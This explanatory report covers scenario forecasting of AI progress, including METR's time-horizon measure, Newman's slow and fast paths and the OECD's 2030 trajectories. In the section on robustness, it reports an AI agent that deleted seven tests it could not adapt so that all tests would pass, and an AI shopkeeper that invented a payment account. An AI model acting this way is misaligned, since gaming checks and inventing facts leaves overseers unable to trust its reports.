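# Scenario forecasting of near-term AI progress: how early indicators point to different futures

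## What a scenario forecast is, and how an indicator tells two futures apart

Scenario forecasters describe several coherent ways the future could go, called scenarios, then watch for signs of which one is under way. Planners have long used this method for energy, defence and climate policy. In the 2020s, governments, think tanks and independent researchers began using it for artificial intelligence, where nobody knows how capable the systems will be in three or four years. A scenario's trajectory is the course of AI capability over time, and progress may stall, slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate. An indicator is something observable early that is more likely on one trajectory than on another.

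Scenario forecasting is appealing partly because forecasts of a single date vary so widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared the dates that different methods give for human-level AI. The median answer in a 2023 survey of researchers was 2047. In early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus forecast about 2033, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

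### Four kinds of forecast

A point forecast is a single value. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a point forecast from January 2026 for the length of software task AI could complete by the end of the year, measured in the hours a human engineer would need. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Readers can check this number against the result, but they can't tell from it whether 12 or 30 hours would be surprising.

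Cotra's actual forecast was a probability distribution with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours, and a 20% chance of one above about 40. By early March, a new model from the AI company Anthropic had an estimated 12 hours, compared with five for a model two and a half months older, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A probability distribution doesn't explain why the result would be high or low.

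A detailed storyline explains why events happen as well as when. One example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, which follows one timeline through growing computing power, new algorithms and the incentives of institutions. The European think tank CFG cites it in the method notes to its 2025 scenario set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. The best-known successor is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story contains ten events, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. One wrong detail is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the story.

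The last kind is a set of contrasting scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, has five. The office grouped them into three trajectories, in which the rate of progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. It gave no likelihoods because, it argued, calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That is defensible for testing a policy against each future in turn. It is harder to defend when a planner wants to know which future is arriving, because treating an event as a sign of one scenario over another means judging the event more likely in the first. The five scenarios also overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix them. The three trajectories exclude one another, so evidence can distinguish between them more clearly than between the scenarios.

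### What drives AI progress

Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers that are set during training. A computer shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text across a vast library of writing.

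How well this works depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the processing power that developers use for training. Researchers have found that error falls in a regular way as compute, data and network size grow together, and Sarma and colleagues count these "scaling laws" among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value. A larger network needs more data to use its size well, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute, so doubling both algorithmic efficiency and compute has the same effect as quadrupling compute alone. Algorithms improved faster than forecasters had assumed. A well-known compute-based model from 2020 put human-level AI around 2050, and according to Sarma and colleagues, versions with newer trend data give central estimates around 2030.

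Reinforcement learning usually comes after the text-prediction stage. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The method suits verifiable tasks, such as code with tests or a proof that a computer can check, because a machine can grade millions of attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

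Progress can therefore be fast in one kind of work and slower in another, for a reason forecasters understand in advance. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. But the newest models rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

### The time horizon

Cotra's forecast uses the time horizon, a measure on which much of the debate about AI's pace depends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a given probability. The 50% horizon is the length at which the system succeeds half the time.

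Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which ranged from picking out the right kind of file (three seconds) to projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the average time of the successful ones set a task's length. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

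p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. Each system has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), and at that slope a system completes a little over a third of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

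On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240), which means it grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for how long the AI works on its own. METR notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is with people new to the work, and on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers.

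The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon measurement for telling trajectories apart. Some tasks are harder for machines than their human times imply, and such errors shift all the models' horizons together with little effect on the slope. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human timings to the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

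Even the slope needs careful interpretation, because a run of quick doublings may partly reflect which part of the scale the models are crossing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

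The tasks also leave out most of what makes ordinary work messy. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, benchmark scores implied horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

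### How much a sign is worth

Intelligence analysts have used indicators for decades. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, defined an indicator of a development as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without that development. A forecaster also needs to know how likely the observations would be if the development were real, because observations that are just as unlikely with it as without it are not evidence for it.

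The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign on one path divided by its probability on the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the sign equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates, and assume even starting odds between a slow path and a fast one.

| Sign | Probability on the fast path | Probability on the slow path | Likelihood ratio | Fast path if the sign appears | Fast path if it does not |
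|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |

Sign B is more likely to appear than sign A, and it is the kind of event that journalists report as confirmation of fast progress, but its appearance barely changes the forecast. Its absence would change the forecast more, because that is unlikely on both paths but twice as probable on the slow one. Averaged over whether the sign appears or not, watching for A moves the forecast by 30 percentage points, compared with five for B.

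The starting probability also matters. Someone who gave the fast path only a 10% chance would raise that to about 31% after seeing sign A. Two people who agree on how strongly sign A favors the fast path can therefore both see it and still disagree about how likely that path is.

A real case from November 2026 had the same structure. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. As part of their response, they kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new figure, which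 is a way of applying Bayes' rule. All the forecasters then shifted to expecting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027.

The 4% alone does not determine how much they should have changed their views. A surprising result supports another view only to the extent that the view made that result likely, and a measurement error is always one possible explanation. The size of the update also depends on the question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treated the same estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because shortages of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

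Good indicators are hard to find. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. In a test with eight forecasters who had strong track records, the average interview question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The panel was small, but the gap suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

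Even the best indicators may do little to resolve disagreements between forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the top indicators due by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between sceptical and worried forecasters. That project concerned catastrophe by 2100. Forecasts of AI capability a few years ahead should allow stronger indicators, because less can happen between the indicator and the outcome.

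### When two signs are really one

Suppose a second sign appears with the same probabilities as sign A. If the two signs are independent on each path, their ratios multiply to 16 and the probability of the fast path rises to 94%. If the second sign only repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. Most real cases fall between these two, and the size of the update depends on how likely the second sign is on each path given that the first has already appeared. If it is 0.95 on the fast path and 0.85 on the other, for instance, the second sign adds less than two percentage points.

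Coding benchmarks are the obvious example, because a company that puts more reinforcement learning into code will raise its scores on several of them at once. Kwa and colleagues found the same exponential pattern on a separate set of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified, with a shorter doubling time. That helps to rule out a quirk of one test, but it is much weaker evidence about work that no machine can grade, because SWE-bench Verified also consists of automatically checkable software problems. A rise in the quality of research proposals, as judged by experienced scientists, would be closer to an independent second sign.

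The same doubt applies to agreement among forecasters, whose methods are only partly independent. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift toward earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. But prediction markets often move after a major model release, and the researchers who answer surveys have seen the same release.

### From barrier to trajectory to indicator

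Scenario builders can find indicators by starting from barriers, the limits that would slow progress unless developers overcame them. One barrier is the supply of training text, which CFG turned into a yes-or-no factor. The "data wall" counts as breached if developers have increased the amount of useful, high-quality text at least fivefold, for example through synthetic (machine-generated) data or through self-play, in which a system produces its own practice material. CFG reasoned that if the wall held, it would hold back further scaling after a certain point and would probably keep AI from speeding up AI research as a whole threefold.

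Progress slows if developers can't overcome the shortage of text, but if they can, lack of text is no reason for a slowdown. To tell which is happening, an observer needs a sign that would appear in one case and not the other. An announcement that a company trains on synthetic data is a weak sign, since a company short of text would try this whether or not it worked. A much better sign would be a larger model, trained mostly on synthetic text, that improved as much as the scaling laws predict for text written by people. That result would be common if developers had overcome the shortage and rare if they hadn't, but companies tend to keep such results to themselves.

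The time horizon is public, but it is further along the causal chain and is affected by several causes. A longer doubling time would support the slower trajectory without showing that data was the reason. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend in METR's early-2026 figures, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for a different reason. Developers can increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute budget while its share is small, but only about as fast as the budget once its share is large. A chip shortage would have a similar effect on the time horizon trend.

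A short doubling time is just as ambiguous, because reinforcement learning on code could keep the horizon rising for a while after useful text had run out. METR's estimate for Anthropic is somewhat more informative because it concerns overall progress. A company moving at about twice its historical rate in late 2026 had probably not yet hit a data wall, though it could hit one later. The AI-driven part of that acceleration was still well short of CFG's threefold mark.

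## Two scenarios written to find indicators: Steve Newman's slow and fast paths

Steve Newman, a veteran programmer at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, also worked from barriers to indicators in January 2025. He published his essay as *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (2025) and, lightly edited, on the forum LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. Newman defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. He described the slowest path he could argue for, leaving out wars, other catastrophes and deliberate pauses, and then the fastest one he could take seriously. He gave neither path a probability, and drew his list of indicators from the differences between them.

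### The slow path

On the slow path, the growth of 2018 to 2023 cannot continue because good training text becomes too scarce and larger models too expensive. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, keep improving, but only on self-contained tasks with clear right and wrong answers. Problems that take a person more than a few hours stay especially difficult, because nobody knows how to train the judgement needed to choose among so many possible steps. Agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, mostly disappoint. Getting past these limits takes breakthroughs as large as reasoning models, and breakthroughs of that size come only every few years. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world is otherwise much the same.

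AI also helps AI companies less than one might expect. It speeds up the people looking for breakthroughs by only a factor of two, which Newman explains with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI takes over a share p of a job and does that share s times faster, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes half of a ten-hour job ten times faster. That half now takes 30 minutes, the other half still takes five hours, and the whole job goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did its half 1,000 times faster, the whole job would go just under twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over more than 90% of the work, no matter how fast it did its share.

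The formula assumes that the job stays the same, but people can reorganise a job around whatever has become easy. Newman gave an example in *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an early 2026 essay for the newsletter Second Thoughts. Agents are weak at high-level decisions but can carry out tasks with little human effort, so instead of choosing the best approach, a user can sometimes tell the agent to try every option.

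Readers of the LessWrong version disagreed about the factor of two. One gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would make an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. Another thought a factor of two was about the most near-term AI could achieve, because compute and the judgement of senior researchers limit experiments more than programming does.

### The fast path

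On the fast path, synthetic data works well, so a company with enough compute can make the training data it needs. AI tools also do more and more of the engineering, so compute substitutes for talent as well as data. For a while, AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding but poor at setting a research agenda. Companies make up for this by running an enormous number of experiments, some of which succeed by luck.

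This path still needs about one major breakthrough a year. Newman expected one to give AI access to practical knowledge about its surroundings, partly through notes and to-do lists that it keeps and revises. Another would probably be continual learning. Others would let AI handle messy problems that can't be separated from their context. He had no clear idea how that could happen quickly, but included it because the path fails without it.

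His earliest date for AGI also depends on counting breakthroughs. He saw one in the roughly two years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its reasoning model o3, judged that AGI needed several more, and allowed at least twice that time for them. He therefore found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 unless several lucky advances came together. The calculation is fragile because it extrapolates from a single event. If breakthroughs arrive at random, seeing one in two years gives a 95% confidence interval for their average rate that runs from fewer than one a decade to nearly three a year.

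### The indicators

| Indicator | On the slow path | On the fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Gains stay within checkable tasks | Gains spread to tasks without clear answers, and reliability improves |
| Work outside the chat window | People cut out self-contained pieces to hand over | AI finds the context itself, for instance in a company's files |
| Robustness | AI stays easy to distract and to trick | Silly mistakes and successful tricks become rarer |
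| Agents | Results stay mostly poor | Wide use from 2026 |
| Long tasks in real use | Anything over a few hours stays difficult | Users find ever longer tasks worth the wait and the cost |
| Adoption beyond enthusiasts | Uneven and slow | AI adapts to a workplace as a new employee would |
| Larger models | A smaller gain than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | A broad jump, at least like that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
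| Capital spending | Growth may pause | Growth stays geometric |
| Breakthroughs | One every few years | At least one a year |

Newman expected the fast path to bring major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

### Reasoning

By December 2026, AI models had reached the benchmark scores Newman was looking for. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic disciplines, the best score in early 2025 was 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).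 Newman would call a score superhuman if it beat what elite specialists would get by each answering the questions in their own field. Specialists have almost no room to beat 97.6% on FrontierMath, but they might beat 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam.

These scores are weak evidence for the fast path, because Newman expected increasingly impressive benchmark results on the slow path too, and named FrontierMath as an example. The year's mathematical proofs are stronger evidence. They settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, whereas on the slow path AI struggles with anything that takes a person more than a few hours.

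In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

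It's less clear how much of the strategy came from AI, which matters because AI lacks strategic judgement on the slow path. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for the fluid equations after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

A proof is also the clearest case of a verifiable task. ARC-AGI-3 is somewhat broader, since it puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal without written instructions, but a computer scores this test too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, lists the gap between clean and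 messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Reasoning has therefore improved as much as Newman asked on checkable problems, but nobody has yet shown the same improvement elsewhere.

### Spending and long tasks

Capital spending is the easiest indicator to judge. Newman reported in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, May 2026) that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or more than tripling each year. Cheaper chips can't explain growth that fast, especially when rents for four-year-old chips were rising, so companies must have been spending much more.

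One instruction could also keep an agent working for minutes or hours. Engineers often ran many agents at once, and some spent hundreds of dollars a day. Newman knew of teams that spent $1,000 a day and were looking for useful ways to spend more. The models' abilities had grown quickly too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

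Nearly all of this evidence comes from software, and heavy use doesn't prove that the results are valuable. Newman admitted that much of his own AI-assisted coding had gone into getting better at AI-assisted coding. He also cited Tom Cunningham's warning that people use AI for "cadillac tasks", which would take a long time unaided but add little value. Spending and long tasks are also not independent signs, because the demand for chips came largely from coding agents.

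### Agents, adoption and robustness

Newman's view of agents shifted within about six months. He opened Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025), written that August, by saying that agentic AI "seems farther off than ever". When Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, it invented a payment account and sold some products at a loss. It also announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. In another experiment, GPT-5 had a week to complete as many computer games as possible, and spent it making near-random moves in Minesweeper and trying to share a spreadsheet. Newman concluded that robust real-world ability was still years away.

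By early 2026, Newman was describing a "phase change" in coding agents, probably set off by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model the previous November. He had stopped writing code in 2023, but in one weekend an agent did most of the work of connecting his email, messages, calendar and other services to a tool of his own. People with no technical training could now build serious applications. This is consistent with his earlier essay, in which he wrote about agents operating in the wider world and already said that coding agents could handle moderately sized tasks. Agents had arrived in software, but software was only part of what he had listed.

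Use elsewhere was much lower. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Analysis* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that 88% of organisations used AI, but that the share deploying agents was in single digits in nearly every business function. On the fast path, agents were supposed to enter a wide range of workplaces in 2026. Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year agent-based engineering took off at OpenAI, but Newman had assumed that AI companies would be full of early adopters.

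Low adoption is hard to interpret, however, because the figures don't separate its possible causes. Newman wrote that regulation and entrenched interests could limit AI's use in the wider economy without slowing its development. If inertia were the main obstacle, he would take that as a sign that AI was still inflexible, because a flexible system should fit into a workplace with little effort.

AI's results outside the chat window were similarly mixed. Newman's test case was a marketing campaign for which AI would have to find the product details, brand rules and past results in a company's files. Anthropic released CoWork for this kind of work and OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, though Evans (2026) found ChatGPT Work chaotic and confusing. Access to the right material also doesn't guarantee a useful result. The reporter Jessica Lessin had Claude turn her notes from a trip to the Davos conference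 into slides, which were mostly accurate but too general to be useful to anyone who followed the technology industry closely.

Robustness had the weakest record. In early 2026, Newman still thought agents weren't ready to deal with a hacker, a scammer or even a sharp negotiator. He reported that when he told an agent to change some code and make sure all the tests passed, it removed seven tests it couldn't adapt. Even for easily checked software work, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 90% time horizon much lower than the headline figure, so an employer who needs the right result nearly every time can delegate far less work to agents.

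### Larger models and breakthroughs

Newman hoped to see a larger model with broad improvements by the end of 2025. That August, Greenblatt observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, had produced no very large jumps, which fitted the slow path. The following spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos broke records on software benchmarks and was remarkably good at finding security flaws. That may have been the jump Newman hoped for, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from size, because leading American companies now rarely publish their methods. In October, Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the text-prediction stage of training was still delivering gains. A complete stall therefore looks unlikely, although any jump came later than Newman hoped.

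Breakthroughs are even harder to judge, because Newman never defined the word. He asked for a fundamentally new technique rather than just an impressive model, but a footnote also allows for steady progress that crosses a threshold and suddenly changes AI's abilities. Coding agents in late 2025 fit the footnote well, though they hardly qualify as a fundamentally new technique.

Continual learning, the breakthrough Newman most wanted to see, remains in dispute. The analyst Ben Thompson holds that current language models don't learn continuously. Reece (2026), a programmer, replied in September that the models' memory had become almost indistinguishable from learning, citing seven megabytes of notes that a coding agent had built up. Such notes are close to what Newman meant by access to practical knowledge, but a model that reads its notes before each task hasn't necessarily gained a new skill.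 Newman expected work on memory to take years and thought it might be as large a project as the language models themselves.

Some researchers doubt that such breakthroughs are necessary. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports a talk by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, about AI that works alone for long periods, learns continuously and far surpasses people at many tasks. Toner suggested that building it required no extraordinary breakthrough and guessed that it might be five to ten years away. If she is right, a year without a breakthrough would be much weaker evidence for the slow path than Newman supposed.

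### The speed of AI research

Newman thought the most important question was how far AI was speeding up AI research, but he left it off his public list because he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see the answer. By May 2026, he was writing that AI seemed to be starting to accelerate its own development that year. In November, METR gave outsiders a numerical estimate for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* how many people revised their forecasts in response.

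The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate applies to AI progress, while Newman's factor of two applies to the researchers' own work. Progress also depends on compute, so a 1.7-fold speed-up probably requires a larger gain in what researchers get done. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic had already reached or passed the speed-up that Newman's slow path allows, nine years before that path ends.

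## The OECD's four trajectories to 2030

In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published four trajectories for AI to give governments a range of futures to plan for. Newman had written his two paths for a different purpose, to find signs that would tell them apart. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe what AI could do in mid-2030 if progress stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated. They also calculated a time horizon for each trajectory, so the four are easier to check than Newman's paths, which he described mostly in words.

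The OECD used information available up to October 2025. It reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and asked its expert group on AI futures to comment. It assigned no probabilities to the four trajectories because it judged the uncertainty too great, and it concluded that the evidence couldn't exclude any of them. The specialists interviewed tended to expect that AI's abilities in 2030 would match one of the middle two trajectories, slowing or continuing progress. Some thought AI could plausibly reach or pass human level by then, while others doubted it would even within decades.

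The paper doesn't represent the OECD's official view. But the OECD notes that it contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of AI risks.

### Nine scales of ability

The OECD measures AI on nine "capability indicators", which are scales of ability rather than early signs of a particular future. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Metacognition, for example, covers how well a system checks its own reasoning and calibrates its confidence. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in a natural environment. The starting scores describe the best systems of late 2024, and the scores for 2030 are illustrative.

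| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
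| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Some of the scales do little to distinguish neighbouring trajectories. Language and social interaction each end at the same level whether progress slows or continues. Creativity, memory, vision and the two physical abilities each end at the same level whether progress stalls or slows, because whole levels are too coarse to show the smaller gains expected on the slowing trajectory. Only problem solving and metacognition end at a different level on each of the four trajectories.

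### Why progress would stall, slow, continue or accelerate

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They can do some tasks that take a person hours, but they need detailed prompts and a person to review the results. This could happen if larger models and more training in reasoning stopped bringing gains, or if developers ran out of compute, data or money. It also requires that no new invention restarts progress. The OECD compares this with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply beyond that.

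OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave some support to the idea of a stall. OpenAI marketed it as its largest model and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, yet users who compared answers preferred neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-5 to an updated GPT-4o. But those users may have been reacting to tone, and some of the experts suggested that many users don't ask the kind of specialised question on which GPT-5 had improved. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition for high-school students, while GPT-4o scored 42%. The authors also thought five years would probably bring some useful inventions, which counts against a complete stall.

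On the slowing trajectory, developers have already made the easiest improvements. Antibiotic discovery slowed in this way when researchers, having found many new drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s, ran out of ones their methods could easily find. AI in 2030 can complete well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, but people still have to define the tasks and review important decisions. Rising costs are one reason to expect a slowdown, since each generation of OpenAI's models up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Another is that training in reasoning may not carry over to subjects without checkable answers. However, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, and further savings would offset some of the cost.

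In the continued progress scenario, AI improves as much from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. By 2030, it can complete many digital projects that would take a professional about a month, though it remains weaker in physical and complicated social settings. This scenario requires developers to keep increasing compute and data without hitting a hard limit before 2030, and to find at least partial solutions to AI's weaknesses in memory and learning. The historical comparison is Moore's law, under which chips' computing power doubled about every two years for five decades.

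On the accelerating trajectory, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work, partly because it helps to develop its successors. The OECD compares this to the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell at an increasing rate as new methods replaced old ones. Its evidence on whether AI speeds up software development was mixed. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, coding assistants made developers 26% faster, but in a separate trial they made experienced developers about 20% slower.

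Investment, public caution and government policy could also contribute to any of the trajectories by slowing progress or speeding it up. A flat time horizon would therefore be evidence of a stall, but it would not show what caused it.

### Uneven progress

The four trajectories assume that AI's abilities keep improving at about the same rates relative to one another. To see what happens if they don't, Hobbs and colleagues added two variants to each trajectory. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of continued progress, systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning, but still can't retain what they learn on the job. Larger context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once), databases of notes and regular retraining don't make up for this. The systems end one level lower on memory than on the main trajectory, and also one level lower on social interaction and problem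 solving, because these depend on remembering people and circumstances.

"Forgetful AI" shows why continual learning, which Newman treated as one of the missing breakthroughs, doesn't by itself determine whether progress is fast or slow. AI could improve quickly at tasks that fit into one session and still be a poor replacement for an employee who has to learn a job over months. Short, self-contained tests alone would not reveal this weakness.

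In "Digital-Only AI", vision and physical skills fall behind. The accelerating trajectory has two variants, one that adds human-level physical skill and one that adds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks.

"AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of the stall, partly matches 2026. In it, AI gets better at coding and mathematics but not much better elsewhere, which resembles the gap between checkable work and work that needs judgement. But AI in this variant also can't link steps together over long periods, which is no longer true of coding agents. If 2026 is part of an uneven future, AI in that future is much more capable than the stall allows.

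### The arithmetic behind the trajectories

In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues extend the time-horizon trend to mid-2030. For software, they start from a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. Their projection for continued progress is 24 days, which is consistent with counting from October 2025 to June 2030. Those 56 months allow eight doublings, which turn 137 minutes into 35,072 minutes, or 24.4 days.

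If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stays at 274 minutes, a little over four and a half hours.

If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before: 7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8, and so on. Adding these up gives the time for n doublings:

T(n) = 7 × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3 months

Four doublings take about 43 months and the fifth takes another 20, so June 2030 falls partway through the fifth. Setting T(n) to 56 gives n ≈ 4.7 and a horizon of about 58 hours.

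If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

T(n) = 7 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 = 70 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so T(n) approaches 70 months but never reaches it. This means infinitely many doublings fit before August 2031, when the formula would give an infinite horizon. Any rule that shortens each doubling by a fixed percentage has this problem, so it can describe an acceleration for a while but breaks down well before the end date.

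| Trajectory | June 2030 by the formula | The OECD's figure | Formula result in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| Slows | 58 hours | 2 days | 1.4 |
| Continues | 585 hours | 24 days | 15 |
| Accelerates | about 90,600 hours | over 1 month | about 2,260 |

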